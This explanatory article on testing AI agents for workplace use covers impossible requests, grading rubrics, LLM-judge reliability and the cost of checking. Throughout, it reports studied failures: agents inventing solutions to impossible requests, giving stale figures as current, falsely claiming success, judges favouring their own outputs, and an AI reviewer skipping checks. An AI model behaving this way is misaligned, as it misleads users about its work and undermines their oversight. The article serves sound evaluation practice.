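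To stop an agent from earning credit by asking about everything, the company can add a second version of each request that includes the missing detail, so that asking for it is right only in the first version. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores questions with a form of F1, so an agent loses points both for gaps it doesn't ask about and for needless questions. Chen and colleagues require the necessary questions but don't penalise extra ones, since some may be reasonable. A firm whose partners are hard to reach would probably prefer to penalise needless questions.

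The person or program that answers an agent's questions must know the facts. In one case in *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed. The agent passed when it got the original request and asked nothing.

### Impossible requests

Agents mostly invented a solution when AlphaEval gave them contradictory procurement requests. Lu and colleagues don't report exactly how often agents did this, but they consider it particularly dangerous because somebody may act on the invented solution.

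Suppose a buyer needs eight boards, the cheapest suitable board costs $1,400, and the budget is $10,000. Eight boards cost at least $11,200, so no order can meet the request. A test made up only of such requests would give full marks to an agent that refuses everything. The company should therefore pair each one with a nearly identical request that has a solution, here the same order with a budget of $12,000, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly:

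| What the agent does | Budget of $10,000 | Budget of $12,000 | Credit for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always places an order | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Always refuses | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Checks whether the order fits the budget | Right | Right | 1 |

Someone has to verify that an impossible request is in fact impossible. If a single board could do the work of two, for example, this request would be possible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made solvable tasks impossible by removing a tool that every successful attempt had used. People checked a sample of these tasks and confirmed that just over 94% were impossible, so an agent may occasionally have been right to continue.

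The nine models in that study wrongly carried on with 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks, although they were instructed to judge first whether each task was feasible. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate and Qwen3.5-9B the highest. But Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on more of the original, solvable tasks (57.9%, against 51.1% for GPT-5.5), so a company that tested only those would have preferred it.

The newest models are much better at this, at least in engineering. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one changed number or assumption made the second problem physically impossible. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, although they had no warning that some might be flawed.

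The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems but also 14 solvable ones, each time only because the calculation was hard to do by hand. A grader can catch rejections made for the wrong reason by requiring an explanation. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, counts a refusal as correct only if the model identifies what is wrong with the question. For the boards, the agent would have to point out that eight of them cost at least $11,200.

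One run isn't enough to show how a model behaves. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 when Yang and Wang tried again about a day later. They couldn't tell whether the model had changed or its results normally varied that much.

The answer options given to an agent also affect its results. Yang and Wang first let models mark a problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". When they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from nine, but solved only 19 of the possible ones, down from 24. The number of pairs in which it handled both the possible and the impossible problem correctly rose from 8 to 19. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had already rejected 27 impossible problems, fell from 26 correct pairs to 25. A company that adds such an option to its own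 forms should retest both possible and impossible requests.

Three fairly recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 impossible problems in the first round. In 11 of these cases, the model wrote that the problem was flawed and answered a corrected version, but still marked the original as solved. An engineer reading the whole reply would see the remark, but a program reading only the status would miss it. An agent could likewise mention in its message that the boards exceed the budget and still save an ordinary-looking order file, so the test should check both the message and the file. The agent may suggest buying seven boards for $9,800 or raising the budget by $1,200, as long as it leaves the choice to the buyer.

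### Old facts given as current ones

An agent can also invent an answer when it fails to find one. One AlphaEval task called for the latest funding of Harvey AI, a company that makes software for lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave figures from an earlier round:

| | Correct answer | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding round | Series F | Series D |
| Amount raised | $160 million | About $300 million |
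| Company's value | $8 billion | About $3 billion |

The model didn't warn that its figures might be out of date, and it made the same mistake in both Claude Code and Cursor. By Lu and colleagues' rough count, about 30% of the retrieval failures were of this kind, with the model falling back on old training data after a search failed. Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to express uncertainty.

A company can test for this by asking for figures that changed recently and requiring a date and source for each. It can then repeat the task with the search tool blocked. In this second test, the agent should report that it couldn't find a current figure, an answer that would get no credit when the search works. The answer key also needs a date, because a figure such as a startup's total funding may change after the experts write the key.

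Tests should check separately whether models find bad news. No model reported the distressed sale of the start-up Robin AI, although the task asked about failures. The models had searched for AI start-ups in general, found mostly success stories and never searched for bankruptcies.

### False reports of success

Agents also make unfounded claims about their own work, as they did when they reported flawed office tasks as done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, from November 2026, examines how this happens in programming. The researchers searched logs of real conversations for cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims:

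| Type | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent counted 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as the established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new version healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

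A few claims fall under more than one type. Because every case began with a developer's complaint, the table can't show how common false reports are. To estimate that, the researchers drew a separate sample of 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The conversations come from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ.

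This kind of failure therefore occurs in coding as well as in office work. A benchmark such as SWE-bench misses it because the scoring program tests the patch but does not check what the agent wrote about it. The agent that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests, but its changes never reached the pull request the developer was waiting for. Developers needed a median of three further messages to sort out a false claim.

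Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, also found agents falsely claiming success in simulated customer service. In most settings, they did so in 45% to 48% of the tasks they failed, but only 3% in telecom support. The language models Advani used as judges were poor at spotting these cases, partly because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success.

Comparing each claim with the record of what the agent did works better. In the coding study, GPT-6 Astra did this using a checklist based on the study's four types. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

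They also recommend scoring the report separately from the work, and propose a way to test the scoring. The company takes one finished piece of work and writes three reports on it. If the work is a market report with eight sections, and the agent has checked the figures in six, the first of the three might state that all the figures are verified, the second that six sections are verified and two are not, and the third that nothing is certain. The work should get the same score each time, but only the second report should get full marks for honesty. If the third did too, agents could earn those marks by never making a definite claim, and the investor would have to check all eight sections again.

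## Grading the work and deciding whether the system is ready

Once an agent has attempted a company's test tasks, someone has to grade the results and decide whether the grades are good enough. The investment firm could have a program compare the figures in the agent's market reports with known answers, or have a language model score the reports against a rubric. Analysts could compare the agent's reports with a colleague's without knowing who wrote which. The partner who asked for a report could also say whether it is good enough to use.

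### Four ways to grade

| Method | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Does the output match a known answer or rule? | It covers only what someone could specify beforehand |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | Which of the listed points does the work meet? | The judge makes mistakes, and the list may omit something |
| Blind expert comparison | Is the work as good as a professional's? | It is slow, and work can lose the comparison and still be usable |
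| Acceptance by the user | Would this person use the work? | The person may overlook errors |

An exact check is very easy to repeat and gives the same result every time, so it suits dates, totals and file types, but it can still be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues list grading faults that made agents look worse than they were, including a benchmark with tolerances so narrow that it underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. They also studied an airline customer-service benchmark and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the leading agents' success over five repeated attempts by nearly 50%.

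For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rank unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Other experts later reviewed deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They rated about 29% of these as bad or catastrophic and preferred the model's version in 23%. Roughly half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so a company that counted every loss as a failure would reject a lot of usable work.

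The most direct test of readiness is to ask the person who would use the work, and Epoch AI comes close to this by grading against its own staff standard. But people can accept polished work that solves the wrong problem. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) collects 223 workplace tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation is wrong. In one, a model drafts a performance plan for an employee without taking into account that the employee is a protected whistleblower. A busy manager might well approve that plan. The partner should therefore judge a market report last, after a program has checked the file and an analyst has checked the choices the rest depends on, such as the start-up's industry.

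### Why a good average can hide an unusable file

AlphaEval combines the checks on a task into a weighted sum:

task score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Each e is the result of one check, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight that experts gave to that check. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the content of a market report has a weight of 0.8 and scores 0.9, while the format has a weight of 0.2 and scores 0 because the file won't open. The total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. A second report with weaker content (0.65) and a perfect format (1) also gets 0.72. The totals are equal even though the partner can read and edit only the second report.

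AlphaEval doesn't always grade this way, since Lu and colleagues mark its core procurement tasks as pass or fail. But the problem isn't unusual. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, uses 129 criteria. When all of them apply, the right file extension is worth 0.08% of the score and an accurate final calculation is worth 10.36%. A workbook with the wrong final answer could score almost 90% if it met every other criterion.

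The remedy is a pass condition, a requirement that the work must meet however good the rest is. Benchmarks enforce such conditions in different ways. *Bank-World* (2026) sets the weighted score to zero if the work misses any mandatory requirement. Similarly, in a manufacturing task in *Agents' Last Exam*, a cutting program gets no credit for the accuracy of the part unless it first passes a check for collisions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, caps the score of work that fails a condition, for example at 0.60. DeliverBench checks fatal conditions separately and gives them no weight in the score.

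| Rule | Result for the report that won't open |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.72 |
| Weighted sum multiplied by 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum with a cap of 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum and a separate condition | 0.72, marked as failed |

Another approach is to multiply the results instead of adding them, so that one low result reduces the total more. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a weighted geometric mean for this. If the report's format scored 0.1, the weighted sum would be 0.74 and the geometric mean 0.58 (0.9^0.8 × 0.1^0.2). The penalty is larger, but good content still makes up for some of the bad format, so the paper adds rules that block a release outright.

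A company that only wants to know whether it can use a report needs the pass/fail verdict. If it is choosing between two systems that both fail often, it also needs the partial scores, because *ExpertCrowd-SWE* found that pass/fail grading alone would give most systems similar scores. But partial scores can make failed work look better than it is. In *KWBench*, the best of 16 models met the mandatory criteria in 27.9% of tasks, and the outputs that failed still met about half of the other criteria.

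The firm should keep its list of pass conditions short. A requirement belongs on the list if the partner would send the report back for failing that requirement alone. For example, the file must open, the report must cover the right industry, and the figure for the total market must be the same throughout. Lesser faults can lower the score by a few points.

The rubric needs testing too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of a request for a 200-word email with a subject line. The rubric awards ten points for a professional tone and five for grammar and spelling, so a polite 600-word email with no subject line would get full marks. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, requires at least one criterion for every explicit requirement in the request. It also checks that a rubric scores a deliberately degraded deliverable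 differently from the reference version, and that two graders using the rubric independently reach similar results.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Lu and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with two human experts on 20 tasks. The judge and both experts decided whether agents' work met each point of a rubric, 1,000 points in all. Two graders who guessed would also agree some of the time, so the paper reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

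κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

| Graders | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Judge and the stricter expert | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| Judge and the more lenient expert | 89.7% | 0.78 |

A kappa of 0.70 with 85% agreement implies that chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so the judge achieved 35 of the remaining 50 percentage points. It agreed with each expert at least as well as they agreed with each other, which is good support for using it to calculate average scores. This agreement is less reassuring when a single point decides whether a report passes, because the judge and an expert would disagree on 10% to 15% of such verdicts. The judge was also closer to the lenient expert, so a firm with strict partners should expect it to pass some work that they would reject.

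Claude Opus 4.6 was also the top-scoring model in the benchmark, and the three best systems all ran it. This matters because language models tend to favour their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this tendency on tasks where a program can establish the right verdict, so any error is the judge's. The same 12 models produced the work and judged it. On a programming benchmark, GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, but when code failed a criterion, it was about 20 times as likely to pass it anyway if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

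The results were more mixed for less clear-cut work. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself slightly more harshly than it graded others. In *SecRespond* (2026), which covers responses to cyberattacks, judge models from three companies graded every system, and none noticeably favoured its own company's models.

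Self-preference can't fully explain Opus 4.6's lead in AlphaEval, because the model also came first in procurement and software, where programs do most of the grading. In finance, where an LLM judge does much of the grading, the best system with Opus 4.6 scored 70.35 and the best with GPT-5.2 scored 63.39. A biased judge could account for that difference, although Opus 4.6 scored only 45.99 with the same judge when it ran in Codex. Lu and colleagues could settle the question by having another company's model grade the same files.

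A buyer can reduce the problem by choosing a judge from a company whose models aren't in the test, or by taking the majority verdict of several judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five models from different families was less biased than its members but still biased. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so the best models on a panel may all miss the same faults. It also describes methods that send uncertain cases to a more expensive model, though a buyer could send them to a person instead.

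How the firm presents the rubric can also change the verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one point can depend on which other points it grades at the same time. Grading every point separately would prevent this, but Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with separate grading. They also found more self-preference on criteria that subtract points for a fault, so it is safer to have a program or a person check for serious faults.

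LLM judges seem to be weakest at grading form. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, had human reviewers and LLM judges grade the same solutions. The average LLM and human scores were almost identical, but agreement was lowest on presentation and form. For correctness of the result, the correlation between LLM and human scores was 0.76 on solutions by people and 0.62 on solutions by AI. A company would mostly use an LLM judge to grade work by AI, so it should test the judge on such work too.

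*MERCI Cards* (2026), a guide to testing AI for high-stakes uses, recommends running the judge several times on each result and reporting the spread of scores. It also warns against assuming that people who disagree have misunderstood the rubric. The rubric may be unclear, but experts may also disagree about what good work is. In that case, rewriting the rubric until everyone gives the same score would hide a disagreement the company ought to know about.

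### How to read AlphaEval's scores

Lu and colleagues ran their tests in early 2026 with models that several newer generations have since overtaken. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they show how a total can mislead a buyer. The paper covers 14 combinations of model and scaffold, including these five:

| System | Overall | Finance | Procurement | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
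| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 64.41 | 70.35 | 83.35 | 70.95 |
| Cursor with Opus 4.6 | 61.85 | 67.10 | 88.09 | 64.77 |
| GitHub Copilot with Opus 4.6 | 61.31 | 62.12 | 88.09 | 63.07 |
| GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.2 | 54.91 | 63.39 | 74.04 | 61.07 |
| Codex with Opus 4.6 | 53.45 | 45.99 | 79.00 | 54.74 |

The same model scored 64.41 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. Finance accounts for more than a third of that gap, while scores in procurement, research and hiring each differ by less than five points. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code, 15 points lower than in GitHub Copilot. Lu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the scaffold matters as much as the model, because the scores of the six models run in Claude Code spanned 25 points, more than any one model's scores varied across scaffolds.

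The logs can show why a scaffold makes a difference. On one research task, GPT-5.2 scored 0 in Claude Code and 0.4 in Codex. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to Codex's instructions, which encouraged the model to keep searching. On some tasks, the model had cited the limits of its tools and submitted a template with placeholders. A buyer who saw only the zero might have rejected the model, although better instructions could have fixed the problem.

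The overall score gives each of the six fields equal weight, so the 11 hiring tasks count as much as the 23 procurement tasks. Average scores ranged from 30.0 in hiring to 62.0 in technology research, with software third at 56.3. A company that doesn't plan to use agents for hiring should leave that field out of the overall score. The last two systems in the table have nearly the same overall score, but the first leads by 17 points in finance and trails by five in procurement.

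The best system overall was not the best at procurement, where it scored 83.35 and two others scored 88.09. Even this difference may be due to chance. Lu and colleagues ran only the best system three times. They report a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.83 for its overall score, but 1.83 is simply the standard deviation of the three runs. A proper interval for the average of three runs is

± 4.30 × 1.83 / √3 ≈ ± 4.5

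The factor of 4.30 is large because three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. The interval is about 60 to 69, which includes the overall scores of both the Cursor and the Copilot system with Opus 4.6. For procurement, the same calculation gives plus or minus 11.7, more than twice the difference between the systems. These intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, and the scores could vary more with different tasks.

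A small number of tasks also limits what a perfect result can show. An agent that passed all 94 AlphaEval tasks could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, because an agent that fails 3.1% of the time would pass all 94 about once in 20 attempts (0.969^94 ≈ 0.05). Passing all 11 hiring tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of 24%. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives roughly the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect result, although it overstates that rate for very small samples. These calculations treat the tasks as a random sample of similar work, which AlphaEval's aren't.

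### What half-right work is worth

Lu and colleagues also express their results in dollars. They estimate that the 94 tasks would take professionals 2,420 hours and cost $154,000 to $231,000. They multiply the cost of each field's tasks by the agent's score in that field. The best system gets credit for work worth $110,000 to $165,000, and the worst for $70,000 to $105,000. Lu and colleagues suggest that companies compare this difference with the price of a licence.

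The method values a report that scores 50% at half of what an analyst would have cost. But if the partner can't use the report, it is worth nothing, and the time spent reading it is wasted. If an analyst can finish it in five minutes, it may be worth nearly the full amount. The value of imperfect work depends on how long people need to check and repair it, and the dollar figures don't include that time.

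The hours are uncertain too. A language model made the first estimates, which experts then multiplied by factors ranging from 0.33 for procurement to 1.54 for clinical work. Software and finance account for 72% of the total value, so the dollar ranking depends mainly on those two fields.

Lu and colleagues use two systems to illustrate the advantage of ranking by value. Opus 4.6 in Codex has a higher average score than Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code (53.45 against 50.78) but a lower value (at least $86,000 against $89,000). The values differ by about 3%, which is a weak basis for a choice when the estimates are so rough. Ranking by value is still sound advice, since a company should give more weight to the kinds of work it spends more on.

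### What checking costs and what it misses

Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes by hand and 15 minutes to check, and 70% of the agent's reports are usable. The analyst checks every report and rewrites the unusable ones from scratch. The expected time per report is

15 + 0.30 × 60 = 33 minutes

The firm saves 27 minutes per report. If it credited the agent with 70% of the work, following the logic of AlphaEval's dollar values, it would expect to save 42 minutes. The agent saves time only if the share of usable reports is greater than the checking time divided by the time by hand. Here, checking takes 15 minutes and writing a report by hand takes 60, so the share must be above 25%. Work that is quick to do but slow to check is a worse candidate. If tidying a contact list takes 12 minutes and checking it takes 10, more than 83% of the lists must be usable before the agent saves time.

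Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation for GDPval. A professional needed 404 minutes for the average task, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a deliverable. GPT-5 took a few minutes, about 1/90 of the professional's time, but experts preferred its work only 39% of the time. Once the time for reviews and for redoing the other 61% is included, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as it would by hand. With GPT-4o, whose work experts preferred 12.5% of the time, it would have been slower than working by hand.

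Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that redoing every losing deliverable from scratch is the most pessimistic assumption. If repairs took no time, the work would go 3.56 times as fast, so the true figure lies between these two cases. When experts took a second look at GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about 18% of all deliverables as bad or catastrophic. If only those need redoing, the work would go roughly 2.2 times as fast. Newer models produce more usable work, but as long as experts take 109 minutes to review each deliverable, no model can make this process more than 3.7 times as fast.

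All these figures assume that the person checking finds every fault. Suppose instead that the analyst misses a fifth of the unusable reports:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable reports sent out | 0.30 × 0.20 | 6% |
| Reports the analyst rewrites | 0.30 × 0.80 | 24% |
| Expected time per report | 15 + 0.24 × 60 | 29.4 minutes |

The process now takes 29.4 minutes instead of 33, but the entire 3.6-minute saving comes from the analyst failing to rewrite six bad reports in every hundred.

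To decide whether this is acceptable, the firm has to estimate what a bad report costs after it goes out. Lijo proposes calculating the cost at which the tool stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost = time saved per task / increase in the share of bad work sent out

The agent saves 30.6 minutes compared with working by hand. If the analysts' own reports were never bad, the agent would break even if each bad report caused a loss equal to 30.6 / 0.06 = 510 minutes of work, or eight and a half hours. If 2% of their reports were bad, the break-even loss would be 765 minutes. An error that a colleague spots and corrects in half an hour causes a much smaller loss, but an investment based on the wrong market size could cause a far larger one.

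The same arithmetic can show whether a more careful check is worthwhile. Suppose the analyst spent 25 minutes checking instead of 15 and found every fault. The expected time would rise by 13.6 minutes to 43, and no bad reports would go out. The extra care is worthwhile if sending out a bad report is worse than losing about 227 minutes (13.6 / 0.06).

An experiment that Lijo recounts shows how this trade-off can go wrong with people. Consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. The AI therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

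Better AI may not solve this, because people check less when they trust a system more. In Lijo's model of checking, a person who knows the true error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves, and lets through the same share of bad work until the AI is good enough to need no checking. A person who overestimates the AI lets through more. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, reduces checking time and the number of errors that get through.

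Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers, which a firm might use to save its analysts' time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs that used figures from company filings, and some briefs contained a planted error. According to the instructions, looking up a line took three minutes and missing an error wasted ten hours. The true error rate was 30%. The reviewer found every error when the instructions gave that rate, but when they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified didn't help much, because in 26 of the 40 briefs the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

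So a firm that uses an AI reviewer should not give it reassuring remarks about the agent's past performance. The firm should also account for the money and time the review takes. In another of Lijo's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 20 briefs by a smaller model and found nothing to correct. This arrangement cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. In Dasgupta and Shankar's prototype, AI review took 2.5 minutes per document, compared with 30 for human review, but its accuracy on facts was 86%, compared with 98% for people.

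### From a trial to regular use

Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), written for teams that use coding agents, recommends using public benchmark scores only to rule out clearly incapable models. Teams should then compare the remaining models on five to ten of their own common tasks, with the tools and instructions they normally use, and repeat the runs to see whether the results are consistent. A test of this size is enough to reject a poor system, but approving a good one requires more evidence.

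The firm should set its pass conditions and break-even costs before it sees any results, and decide separately for each type of request. In the invented sample from its request log, nine of the agent's ten contact lists passed, and four of its ten tender reviews did. With so few tasks, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100% for the lists and from 12% to 74% for the tender reviews. If checking a tender review takes a quarter as long as writing one, the firm can't be sure that the agent would save time.

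A larger trial can answer that question fairly soon. Suppose 28 of 40 market reports are usable. The 95% interval for the true share is about 53% to 83%, so with a perfect check the expected time would be between 25 and 43 minutes, well below 60. Rare but serious errors are harder to rule out. If none of the 40 reports contains one, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

Choosing the agent's best types of work from the trial results also inflates their apparent success rates, because some types will have done well by luck. In Lijo's example, every task has a true success rate of 80%, and testers call a task reliable if the AI succeeds in at least nine of ten attempts. About 38% of the tasks would earn that label, and their apparent success rate would be 93%. The firm can avoid this by choosing the types with one set of requests and estimating their success rates with another.

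In a limited trial on live work, the agent handles one or two types of request, and an analyst checks every output before anyone uses it. The firm records the time spent writing requests and checking and repairing outputs, because people can badly misjudge how much time they save. Lijo notes that the developers in a METR study misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. A second analyst should recheck a random selection of the approved reports so the firm can estimate how many bad ones get through. Rechecking reports written by people in the same way would show whether the agent's error rate is higher than theirs.

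Someone should also read the logs, especially those from failed runs. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small typing error with one that deletes an entire branch of a project. Each counts as one failure in a pass rate, but a company could tolerate many such typing errors and hardly any deletions. They also describe customer-service agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. If an agent has access to payments or shared files, the firm should make "no harmful action" a separate condition for passing.

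Checking every output takes a lot of time, so at some point the firm will want to stop. Lijo calculates when this makes sense. If an average error takes five minutes to find and ten to fix, but ten hours to deal with once the work has gone out, checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 / (600 − 10)). Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below this limit takes 352 consecutive error-free drafts of the same type of work. Few firms would get that many market reports in a year, though they might well get that many contact lists. For types of work that don't reach this number, the firm can run exact checks on everything and have people focus on the figures where a mistake would do the most damage.

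The evidence from a trial applies only to the versions the company tested. Even within AlphaEval, two of the four models in Codex ran in version 0.80.0 and the other two in 0.111.0. A company should record the versions of the model, scaffold, instructions and judge, and repeat its test when any of them changes. This would also help the many companies that have little confidence in their own updates.

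The old and new versions should do the same tasks, so the firm can see which results changed. Suppose the old version passed 28 of 40 tasks and the new one passes 30. If the new version passes six tasks the old one failed and fails four the old one passed, the improvement could easily be chance. The firm should still examine the four new failures. If one of them is a report with the wrong industry or a payment to the wrong supplier, it should keep the old version, if it still can, or go back to checking every output until it has tested a fix.
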